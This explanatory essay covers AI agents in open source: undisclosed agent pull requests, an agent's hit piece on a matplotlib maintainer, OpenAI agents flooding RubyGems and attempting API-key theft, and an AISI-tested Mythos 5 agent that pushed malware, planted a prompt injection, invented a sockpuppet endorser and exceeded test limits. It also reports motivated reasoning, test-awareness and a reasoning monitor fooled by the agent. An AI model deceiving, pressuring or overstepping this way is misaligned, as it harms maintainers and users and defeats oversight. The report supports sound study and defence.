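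Kai Gritun was an AI agent, but its GitHub profile didn't disclose this, Gooding reports in *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects* for the security company Socket. The agent also emailed maintainers offering to do paid work, and cited its merged pull requests as proof of competence. It was discovered because one maintainer realised from the email that an AI agent had written it.

Nobody has reported anything malicious in the contributions. As far as the public record shows, the projects that merged them got changes their maintainers wanted, and no project gave the account commit access.

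Kai Gritun's case shows how quickly an agent can build a respectable record. More than three months passed between Jia Tan's first message to XZ's mailing list and the first merge, while Kai Gritun had work merged in over 20 projects within about two weeks. But Kai Gritun was fast because it approached many projects at once. Jia Tan gained authority because Collin came to rely on one helper over more than a year, and nothing in Kai Gritun's record suggests that any maintainer relied on it.

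### Is "reputation farming" a fair description?

TechNadu's article calls this reputation farming, which means producing visible activity mainly to look trustworthy. The term was already familiar to maintainers. On 24 June 2024, three months after the XZ disclosure, Pursell (2024), in *Reputation Farming Using Closed Github Issues / PRs*, warned about the practice on a mailing list of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Maintainers had noticed accounts commenting on or approving closed issues and pull requests. Gooding (2024), in *OpenSSF Warns of Reputation Farming Leveraging Closed GitHub Issues and PRs*, explains that this inflates a user's status on GitHub.

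An approval that arrives after the decision does nothing for the project, so it is hard to think of an innocent reason for leaving many of them. Maintainers of the agent OpenClaw describe something similar in an article by GitHub. They report that people copied others' pull requests and submitted the copies as their own. The article covers this under the heading "Reputation became an attack surface".

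Kai Gritun's activity included useful changes, which maintainers at more than 20 projects reviewed and accepted. An agent could have looked busy without making them.

The pattern suggests that the pull requests were meant as advertising. An agent that cared mainly about a particular project would probably have stayed with it, but this one spread its work thinly across projects and then cited it to potential customers. A human freelancer who did the same would be called pushy rather than dangerous. Alexander (2026), an open-source maintainer, says that plenty of people have the same motive. Recruiters often look at candidates' GitHub profiles, and he suspects that a substantial share of the AI-assisted contributions his project now receives comes from people trying to improve their profiles.

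"Reputation farming" fairly describes the apparent motive, but it is misleading if it suggests preparation for an attack. The better complaint is about disclosure, because the maintainers who dealt with Kai Gritun were entitled to know that no such person existed. When maintainers review a newcomer's first patch, they often do extra work, such as explaining the project's habits or tidying up the code themselves, partly in the hope that the newcomer will come back and eventually share the work.

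### The matplotlib dispute

Some projects set aside easy tasks to help new contributors get started. The widely used Python charting library matplotlib labels some of its open problems "Good first issue" for this reason. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request for one that described a possible small gain in speed. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews matplotlib's incoming pull requests, closed it. The Casualty Actuarial Society, whose members use the library, attributes his decision to a policy that requires a human contributor.

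The agent, which also called itself MJ Rathbun, responded with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh. He tells the story on his own blog, The Shamblog, in a series called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The agent's post accused him of prejudice, according to a summary with the same title by the programmer Willison (2026). The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* reports that the agent had looked through his earlier contributions to matplotlib and used them to build a story about hypocrisy and selfishness.

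Shambaugh believes the agent was trying to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. The post put pressure on him regardless of what produced it. It also resembles the complaints of 2022, when Jigar Kumar accused Collin of choking his own repository. Both writers turned an ordinary decision about a patch into an accusation about the maintainer's character.

But Shambaugh was in a better position to resist than Collin had been. matplotlib has other maintainers and a policy he could cite, and anyone could see that the complaint came from the account whose code he had rejected, whereas Kumar had appeared to be an unconnected user. There is also no sign that the matplotlib pull request was meant to do harm. In a later incident reported by the UK's AI Security Institute, however, an agent pressed a maintainer to accept a malicious change.

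The attack still harmed Shambaugh. A post that names a real person can affect their reputation for years, and the publicity made this worse. In a later post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh writes that press coverage of the dispute included quotations attributed to him that an AI tool had invented.

### What the operator did

The AI agent MJ Rathbun remained active on GitHub for several days while nobody took responsibility for it. In mid-February, its operator came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source software.

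The agent ran on OpenClaw, on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. This protected the operator's personal data if something went wrong, but not the people the agent might write about. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so, as Shambaugh points out, no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

The operator says they neither commissioned the post nor read it before the agent published it, and The Decoder reports that they apologised to Shambaugh. The operator's account may well be true. An agent with its own blog and instructions to contribute to software could write such a post after a rejection, and Willison also thought this agent was autonomous enough to have done so. But the main evidence about what the operator knew is their own anonymous account, and they have an obvious reason to minimise their part. People outside the project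 can't fully separate what the agent did on its own from what someone told it to do.

In either version, the operator bears much of the responsibility. They gave the agent the means to publish under its own name, and Shambaugh notes that they never explained why they left it running for six days after the post appeared. A contributor in a dispute with a maintainer usually has a reputation to protect, which gives them some reason to calm down. This agent's account had no reputation worth protecting and its operator was anonymous, so only Shambaugh had anything to lose.

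### The flood at RubyGems

In May 2026 agents caused trouble for many more people, at RubyGems, the package registry for the Ruby programming language. SecurityWeek reported that its maintainers suspended new registrations on 12 May after bot accounts published more than 500 junk packages, some of which carried exploits. The maintainers removed the packages and said that no existing packages had been compromised. Registrations reopened on 16 May.

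Socket linked more than 150 packages to the campaign, which it named GemStuffer. Many of the packages collected meeting calendars and agendas from the websites of London councils such as Lambeth and Southwark. Anyone could already read these pages, and security companies couldn't see the point of collecting them.

According to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026), AI researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx said on 11 September that a swarm of OpenAI agents had caused the flood, which they put at more than 2,000 packages over 11 and 12 May. The first had appeared on 5 May. Five more followed on 26 and 27 May, and another 83 within three hours on 18 June. The figures of 150, 500 and 2,000 don't necessarily conflict, since Socket counted one cluster, RubyGems gave an early total, and the three researchers reviewed the whole episode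 months later.

The agents also ran their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, a site that builds documentation for Ruby packages, and tried to steal other users' API keys, which let a program act on a user's behalf. The attempted theft was the most serious part of the incident, because such keys can give access to packages that other people maintain. According to Adlam's *RubyGems May Attack*, RubyGems found no evidence that the attempts succeeded.

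These agents had no history at RubyGems and did no useful work there, so we can't learn from this case how an agent might earn a reputation. It shows how easily agents can overload a service that lets strangers in by default, without anyone having to trust them first. RubyGems could only stop the flood by shutting out every newcomer, including honest programmers who wanted to publish their first package that week, but not people with established accounts. If such floods become common, registries will have good reason to restrict newcomers more, and existing accounts will become more valuable.

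### How good is the evidence against OpenAI?

The three researchers describe their evidence as circumstantial. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names and fifteen listed "oai" as the author, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026), but anyone could have typed those letters. A tool for detecting AI-written text classified samples from the packages as entirely AI-generated, but that doesn't show whose AI wrote them.

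A comparison with an earlier incident is more persuasive. Also in May, OpenAI's agents took over a little-used German wiki and used it to exchange answers to a timed research task. OpenAI has confirmed that those agents were its own. The agents active at RubyGems in June fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents, and the May packages used the same retrieval methods to fetch similar material. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, also finds this the most convincing part of the case.

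OpenAI then largely settled the matter in a statement quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say* (2026). The company confirmed that its agents had reached the internet through RubyGems, and said they were doing "benign tasks" and looking up public information. It added that the activity appeared to be part of a training run and that it was in touch with RubyGems.

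The statement confirms that OpenAI's agents were there, but it doesn't confirm the number of packages or mention the attempts to steal keys. RubyGems says it can't tell from its own evidence who was responsible. So it is very likely, but not certain, that OpenAI's agents produced the whole flood.

Looking up a council's meeting dates is a benign task, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI asked its agents to attack a registry. The objection is to how the agents went about it. Willison quotes a comment in which one of them described its own code as a "malicious crawler". An operator who gives an agent a harmless goal can still be responsible for the damage the agent does while pursuing it.

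### When maintainers find out

Four months passed between the flood and OpenAI's public confirmation. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, reports that the Nightingale Collective, the non-profit Von Arx leads, said it understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. If this is right, Willison thinks that either OpenAI couldn't find the incident in its own records, even after its agents had caused similar trouble elsewhere, or it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. He considers both bad. The first is arguably more worrying for maintainers, because a company that can't recognise its own agents' activity can't warn anyone about it.

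OpenAI has since disclosed more. By 1 October it had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). It had also announced a framework for reporting such incidents. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure has limits and that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover these events.

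Disclosure by AI companies would also help only with agents they run themselves. A private individual ran MJ Rathbun using several companies' models, and Kai Gritun's agent disclosed that it was an AI only to attract customers.

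## What happened when an AI agent pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code?

In late July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that tests AI models, discovered that an agent it was testing had tried to put malicious code into a stranger's open-source project. AISI published an account a week later, whereas OpenAI took four months to confirm to RubyGems that its agents had been on RubyGems. The agent AISI was testing ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. When someone warned the maintainer about the code, the agent invented a second person to vouch for it.

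Of the known cases involving AI agents, this one most resembles the pressure on Lasse Collin and Debian over XZ Utils. The attacker's side is much better documented here, because AISI has a record of everything the agent did and much of the reasoning it wrote.

### A test with open internet access

AISI was measuring how well models can break into computer networks. It builds simulated networks called cyber ranges, hides a piece of data in each, and leaves an agent to find it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the July exercise compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs.

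AISI gave the agents full internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity, to see the most each model could do. Both choices were common in such tests, but together they left very little except the model's own judgement to protect people outside the test.

SC Media reports that agents working on the new, harder range received the wrong prompt, which had been written for the old range. In those runs, an agent could wrongly conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended limits. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people. It says that such instructions had not clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as people intend and respect the limits they set.

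One Mythos 5 agent searched GitHub for projects that matched the theme of the exercise. It found a developer whose email provider also appeared in the test network's records, and decided that infecting this developer's software would give it control of a machine in that network. The shared email provider was very weak evidence, since many people use the same one. The developer had nothing to do with the test, so the malicious code would not have helped the agent even if the developer had accepted it.

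### The pull request and its invented supporter

The project was myNetwork, a network scanner. Under the name miraholt31, the agent opened a pull request that appeared to fix a crash but also contained malware. It posted a bug report on another of the developer's projects, with a hidden prompt injection meant for the developer's coding agent. It also sent emails under invented names, and some of the emails had malicious downloads.

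Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, came across the pull request while looking for projects to contribute to. He told Reuters, in an interview carried by Carrier Management (2026), that more than 20 employers had turned him down for internships and he wanted to improve his GitHub profile. He posted a warning that the pull request "contains a hidden malware dropper", a program that installs other malicious software.

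The agent altered the code to make it look harmless and insisted that it was. It claimed that the malicious part was left over by accident from private testing. Then a second account, under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany, said she had reviewed the code herself and found no malware. An extract from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) describes, shows that the agent had planned this comment to look like independent feedback. Its first account then thanked the second for "the independent verification".

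Demir began to wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help him check it. Both checks confirmed his suspicion, and he stood by his accusation. The creator of myNetwork agreed with him and closed the pull request "for security reasons". Demir thought he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

Reuters couldn't reach the creator of myNetwork, so the public account of the argument comes from Demir, archived messages and AISI's records. We don't know how much the false endorsement impressed the maintainer, or whether they would have spotted the malware alone. AISI wrote in its summary that a human maintainer caught the malicious code. The maintainer did refuse it, but only after Demir, who had no role in the project, had posted his warning.

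This was lucky, because although anyone can read a public pull request, few small projects have a stranger examining them at the right moment, and even fewer have one who will keep arguing with two apparent users who disagree. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The agent briefly gained access to the isolated environment where a suspicious outsider, apparently Demir, was testing its code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

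AISI found out on the morning of 28 July, when its security team, using general network monitoring, noticed unusual data transfers from a test system. AISI had nothing in place to follow the agents' actions as they worked. It stopped all the runs within an hour, and later worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people the agent had contacted.

### What the counts mean

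AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. These came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

Most of the 19 actions came from the single agent that targeted myNetwork, and the less serious ones included an appeal to GitHub to restore a suspended account. Counting actions therefore overstates the number of attacks, and the share of runs in which a model went beyond the test is more informative. That share was about one in five for Mythos 5 and one in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

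Even these rates are hard to interpret because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. An agent that finds an account and a plan has less to work out, so the rate might be lower for agents without this help. The other five models averaged only about nine runs each, too few to rule out similar behavior in any one of them.

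AISI says the models in these configurations are not commercially available. But iTnews reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into its general-release model, Fable 5. AISI has been checking its earlier tests for behaviour it missed, and had scanned around 40,000 transcripts when iTnews reported on the incident.

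### Telling the agent that the maintainer was real

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and said they were simulated. If it had good grounds for believing this, the incident was mostly a misunderstanding about where the test ended. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether it had such grounds. They work at AISI, so they were investigating their own organisation's incident.

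A model can take in only so much text, so an agent that works for many hours periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues used this process, producing a summary for the point just before the agent submitted its malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 corrections, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

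The researchers let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. A separate tool generated fake but realistic results for the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers also asked the model direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

After about four corrections, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet it kept attacking just as often. With all 16 corrections, it continued in every sample.

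The researchers then added a section stating that the maintainers were real and out of scope, and that the agent must not attack them. Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 samples, which is worrying given the explicit prohibition. But the instruction did stop it in the other 22, which 16 pieces of evidence had not done. With so few samples, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 30%.

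The edited summary also contradicted itself, since it still contained the agent's plan for the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues note that people would often put such a limit in the user's request or the system prompt rather than in a summary of earlier work. Models learn to give the request and system prompt more weight, so a clear instruction there would presumably work better. The result is better evidence about correcting an agent halfway through a task than about setting its limits at the start.

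Of the seven models that the researchers compared, all but Opus 5.5 frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour. The researchers counted preparing for an attack as continuing it, so these results include agents that never sent anything.

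One explanation is that the question makes the model think about harm. In the runs where models attacked, possible harm to real people came up in their written reasoning only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, although they would need details of the training to check. Either way, asking an agent beforehand whether it would deceive a maintainer doesn't tell an operator much about how it will behave.

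### One hundred simulated scenarios

Those experiments began in the middle of an attack that Mythos 5 had already planned. To see how often models would start one, AISI used an automated process to create 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each gave the model a permitted target and a summary of earlier attempts that had failed. The researchers tracked how far it went against an unrelated third party, from investigating them to trying to deliver malicious code. Järviniemi and colleagues report these results for the last stage:

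| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
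| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The zero for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack to be wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw practical barriers that a more capable model might have got past. OpenAI's later models did attack more often. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle in 153 of its 200 runs.

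A bigger difficulty is that models can suspect they are in a simulation or a test. This can make the rate too high, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it wouldn't do to real people. It can also make the rate too low, because a model may hold back if it thinks researchers are checking its conduct.

GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of the first problem. In 89% of runs, it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, which was true. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% and the other models in less than 10%. Astra's 32% may therefore overstate what it would do on the real internet, although the attacks were outside its assigned task in the simulation too. AISI tested the model before its release, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attacked more often than GPT-5.6 Sol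 or GPT-5.5.

The second problem is that some of Anthropic's newer models may have held back because they suspected a test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, so its 60% is probably the least distorted figure in the table. Opus 5.5 and the other recent Claude models did so far more often, and they also attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. A model that holds back only when it suspects a test would get the same results here as one that always behaves well.

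Anthropic is somewhat more optimistic, at least about the reasoning behind the attacks. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and AISI disagree over whether training or awareness explains the newer models' better behaviour. Anthropic had already suggested, in an assessment of four separate incidents from its own testing, that changes in training had reduced biased reasoning. It found some support for this in an experiment where extra alignment training lowered the rate.

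Another test in the same assessment is a reason not to rely on the low figures in the table. Anthropic built a simulated challenge whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which had scored 1% or less in AISI's scenarios, did so about 30% of the time. The tests counted different things, but a task that can't be solved within its permitted scope seems to make this behaviour much more common. The maintainer of a real project cannot know what task a contributor's agent is stuck on.

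### Did Mythos 5 reason its way to a convenient answer?

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it wrongly concluded that its approach was safe and acceptable instead of weighing the evidence properly. They suspect the underlying motivation was to complete the task.

Their main evidence is the quality of the arguments. They asked models whether the maintainer was real and checked the answers for 15 kinds of justification they had judged invalid. Mythos 5 gave more of these than any other model. Its most common argument, in 90% of answers, was that the repository contained an instruction file for a coding agent, so the maintainer must be an AI planted by the test's designers, but many human developers have such a file. Another was that no legitimate test would require an attack on an uninvolved person, so this person had to be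 part of the test. That argument assumes the attack was required. In 12% of answers, the model cited the 2026 date as a sign that its surroundings were artificial.

All the invalid justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers treat this one-sidedness as a sign of bias, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because the maintainer was real. A model that concluded otherwise was bound to have bad arguments, while good arguments for the right answer were easy to find. A fairer test would include cases where the maintainer was simulated, to see whether the model then makes bad arguments that the maintainer is real.

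Two other findings are more convincing. Mythos 5 made these mistakes more often than less capable Claude models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. As its attack went on, it also became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated. The researchers asked another model to judge whether the agent had seen new evidence for a link between the maintainer and the test. The new evidence pointed against a link in 18 of 25 runs and towards a link in only one.

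Anthropic ran what may be the best test of this idea on one of its own incidents, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI during a hacking exercise. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual results of the agent's actions, without the rest of the task. The copies were much more likely than the agent to recognise signs of a real system. They had the same abilities as the agent but no half-finished attack to justify, so the result fits motivated reasoning well.

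Anthropic first said its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later regretted basing such strong claims only on what the models said they believed. The same caution applies to both investigations, which still rely heavily on the models' written reasoning and their answers to questions.

This kind of reasoning can also mislead the people or systems supervising an agent. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, and found that it would have missed the PyPI incident because it accepted the agent's argument that everything was simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, would have caught it.

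The cause is still uncertain. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. Anthropic, which can examine the training, found no single root cause. It found biased reasoning in the training records, but this reasoning did not become more frequent as training went on, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation.

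In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) describes an experiment that supports a related explanation. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations based partly on AISI's incident, the model readily attacked third parties, but it had not behaved nearly as badly before this training. Training that rewards cheating can therefore produce such recklessness, although the experiment doesn't prove that it did so in Mythos 5.

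### How much of the blame belongs to the test?

Willison was most surprised that AISI had run these agents with unrestricted internet access. Given that and the disabled classifiers, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. AISI says its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, and that it did not reconsider the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

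The test made the incident possible by giving the agent internet access, without which it could not have reached myNetwork. Better instructions might also have helped prevent it, judging by how much difference an explicit prohibition made in the later experiment.

But the test design doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than the others. All seven models had the same internet access and no classifiers, yet Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, though it made up only about a third of all runs. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain the behavior either, because AISI found that agents sometimes acted this way even when they had the instructions they needed. No one had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it chose to invent Lena Brandt when it could have withdrawn the pull request or given up.

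In August, Anthropic attributed the AISI incident and its own incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In its October assessment, it called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports. Anthropic said one mitigating factor in its own incidents was that the prompts had falsely told the models they had no internet access. This factor doesn't apply to the AISI incident, because AISI had enabled access on purpose.

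Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to block internet access by default, confirm that each challenge is solvable, state what is out of bounds, and monitor the agent as it works. Each measure addresses something that went wrong at AISI, which has announced similar changes.

So far, only the organisation that ran the test and the one that made the model have analysed the incident in depth. They shared findings while they worked. Each has some reason to prefer the explanation that puts more of the blame on the other, but to their credit, both accept some of it. AISI is giving METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to the transcripts for a separate review, but METR does not appear to have published one yet.

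### How the pressure compares with XZ Utils

The agent used a sockpuppet, as the XZ attackers probably did. In each case, an apparent user with no stake in the matter supported what the attacker wanted, which made a maintainer's doubts look unreasonable. Only the agent's sockpuppet is confirmed, because AISI's records show the agent creating it.

AISI's timeline of the attack covers 34.5 hours, while Jia Tan contributed to XZ for more than two years before adding the backdoor. The agent had done no useful work for myNetwork and had no authority there. It asked a stranger to accept its first pull request, so the attempt was more like the disputed one at F-Droid in 2020 than a long-term deception.

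Pressure from false supporters seems much less effective without the trust that a long record earns. The unknown accounts that pressed Debian to accept the backdoored version of XZ in March 2024 were about as hurried as the agent, so speed alone doesn't explain why the agent failed. Those accounts succeeded because the backdoored version came from XZ's own maintainer. The pull request at myNetwork came from an unknown account, and Demir looked at what it contained.

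The agent also made careless mistakes that a patient human attacker would probably avoid. It chose a target on flimsy evidence and put malware where any visitor to the project could find it. A more capable agent might avoid these mistakes. This agent's writing was already convincing enough for Demir, who told Reuters that he took his opponent for a human because "it was clearly lying to me".

Agents would also make such attempts take less human effort. Whoever ran the accounts that pressed Collin had to write the messages and keep the characters distinct for months. The agent created its characters and argued through them in a single task, and an operator can run many agents at once. Piergiorgio Ladisa, whose survey compared common methods of supply-chain attack, told Reuters that autonomous agents could "dramatically increase the scale" of attempts to trick maintainers.

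No agent is known to have combined this sort of deception with a record of useful work. Kai Gritun had good code merged into more than 20 projects but has not been linked to anything malicious, while Mythos 5 wrote malicious code without such a record. A long con would also require an agent, or its operator, to pursue one goal for months, and AISI's agents had a single task that lasted hours or days. However, later agents took over GitHub accounts that an earlier one had left behind, which shows one way around that limit.

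## What does a good contribution record prove?

The AI agent that tried to get malicious code into myNetwork used a new account, so the maintainer had no record to consider. If the same code had come from an account with two years of helpful reviews and 200 merged pull requests, many maintainers would have read it less closely. That would usually be reasonable, because people who have done good work for years mostly keep doing it. But a record is much better evidence for some things a maintainer might want to know about a contributor than for others.

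### Skill, stakes and intentions

A contributor with a good record may be skilled, have something to lose by misbehaving, or mean well. Two hundred merged pull requests are strong evidence of skill, since someone has checked each one. Whether the contributor has something to lose depends on how much they value their reputation, which the record doesn't show, and the record is even weaker evidence of what they intend to do next.

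Economists who study reputation have mostly dealt with skill and incentives. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) uses a chef as one example. Diners can't see a chef's talent, but they learn about it from each meal. They also can't see whether the chef buys fresh ingredients, and here past meals matter because a chef who cheats diners can expect to lose their business. A long con is more like a talented chef who buys the best ingredients for two years because he plans to poison one particular dinner. The earlier meals were good, but they are no evidence against the plan.

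A maintainer should start with the odds that any contributor is an attacker, then multiply them by the chance that an attacker would produce this record divided by the chance that an honest contributor would. A long record makes an attack less likely, because most attackers want results quickly, as the axios attackers did, and few would work for two years on good patches. But the remaining, patient attackers send the same good patches as an honest volunteer. For them the ratio is close to one, so the two-hundredth patch adds almost nothing to what the maintainer knew about intent after the hundredth.

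Even a harmful change may not show whether the contributor meant harm. Lin and colleagues report that participants at the March 2025 industry meeting thought people could infer the intent behind a commit only from its outcome. But sabotage and an honest bug can have the same outcome.

Researchers have tried to measure good intentions. *Trusting code in the wild* (2024), a study of the Rust ecosystem, draws on earlier work that divides a contributor's trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. It uses network centrality, a measure of how well connected someone is, as a proxy for benevolence. In *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains*, Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues (2025) calculated the centrality of Jia Tan's account within XZ Utils and treated its peaks as a possible warning sign. The first study looked at a network across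 an ecosystem and the second at one inside a single project, but centrality probably doesn't measure intent if a high score can be read as goodwill in one and danger in the other.

### When honesty pays

A maintainer who doesn't know a contributor's intentions might still rely on the contributor's self-interest. Economists model this as a repeated game, in which people deal with each other repeatedly and can punish cheating by withdrawing trust.

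Let v be what trust is worth to a contributor in each period, say a month. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to next month compared with this one. It is below 1 because people prefer benefits sooner and because she might leave the project anyway. Let G be her one-time gain from misusing her access. If she stays honest, she keeps v every month from next month onwards, which is worth this much to her today:

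δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1−δ)

If she cheats, she gets G and loses all of that. Staying honest therefore pays at least as well when

G ≤ δv/(1−δ).

Suppose the programmer who fixed the leap-year bug now has commit access to the date library. Her standing there brings in consulting work worth $1,000 a month, and she values each month's income at 95% of the previous month's. Her reputation is then worth 0.95 × $1,000 / 0.05, or $19,000. She would lose money by accepting $10,000 from a criminal to add harmful code, but would gain by accepting $50,000.

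The formula assumes that the project always catches her and never trusts her again. If there is only some chance of that, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion. A few invented cases show how much the answer depends on her circumstances:

| Contributor | v per month | δ | Chance of losing all trust | Gain at which cheating starts to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled in the project | $1,000 | 0.95 | 100% | $19,000 |
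| Expects to leave soon | $1,000 | 0.50 | 100% | $1,000 |
| Unlikely to be caught | $1,000 | 0.95 | 50% | $9,500 |
| Never valued the reputation | $0 | 0.95 | 100% | $0 |

Most people in her position never make this calculation, because they wouldn't harm their users whatever they stood to gain. The condition matters for the people who would, and it can hold back some of them even if they have no conscience.

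It fails for an attacker who wanted the reputation only to misuse it. Then v is zero, so the right-hand side is zero whatever δ is, and any gain is enough to make misuse worthwhile. Patience ordinarily makes people more reliable, because a higher δ gives the future more weight, but when v is zero it only helps the attacker wait for a large G. Whoever ran the Jia Tan account was patient, and nothing suggests they valued a reputation for work on compression software for its own sake.

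Promotion makes this worse because commit access raises G for anyone willing to misuse it, while it may raise v a little for an honest volunteer, who gains some standing. A maintainer who promotes people strictly on their records therefore offers the largest temptation to whoever has the best record.

### New names, many names and sold names

The threat of losing a reputation is also weaker when people can start again under a new name, as they often can online. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies how cooperation changes when people can freely take new names.

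In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet in random pairs each round, and each player either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two cheats get nothing, and a cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see each name's history. When names are permanent, players can cooperate almost all the time, because they can punish anyone who cheated in the last round. If players can change names freely, a cheat can come back as a newcomer, so players have to treat newcomers badly enough that nobody wants to become one again. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. On one forum for trading playing cards, for example, the newcomer had to mail their card first and hope that the established trader would send one back.

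Open-source newcomers also start at a disadvantage, writing unpaid patches and waiting through slow reviews. This is unfair to the honest ones, but Friedman and Resnick prove that it is hard to avoid. In their model, if a share α of players is replaced by newcomers in each period, distrust of newcomers loses about α/(2−α) of the value of full cooperation, or roughly 5% when α is 10%. No stable arrangement does much better in a large population with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players.

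Dues work well against someone who would cheat, change names and cheat again, but they do little to stop someone who needs to succeed only once. Friedman and Resnick also find that an entry fee high enough to restrain rich players will keep poor ones out. In open source, the poor player is a volunteer with two free evenings a month, and the rich one might be an intelligence agency with salaried staff.

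"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" proposes "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers. A trusted intermediary would give each person a single name for each community, using encryption so that even the intermediary couldn't tell which name belonged to whom. People couldn't escape a bad reputation by changing names, and they wouldn't have to reveal who they are. This wouldn't have stopped Jia Tan, who used one name and had a good reputation until the backdoor was discovered.

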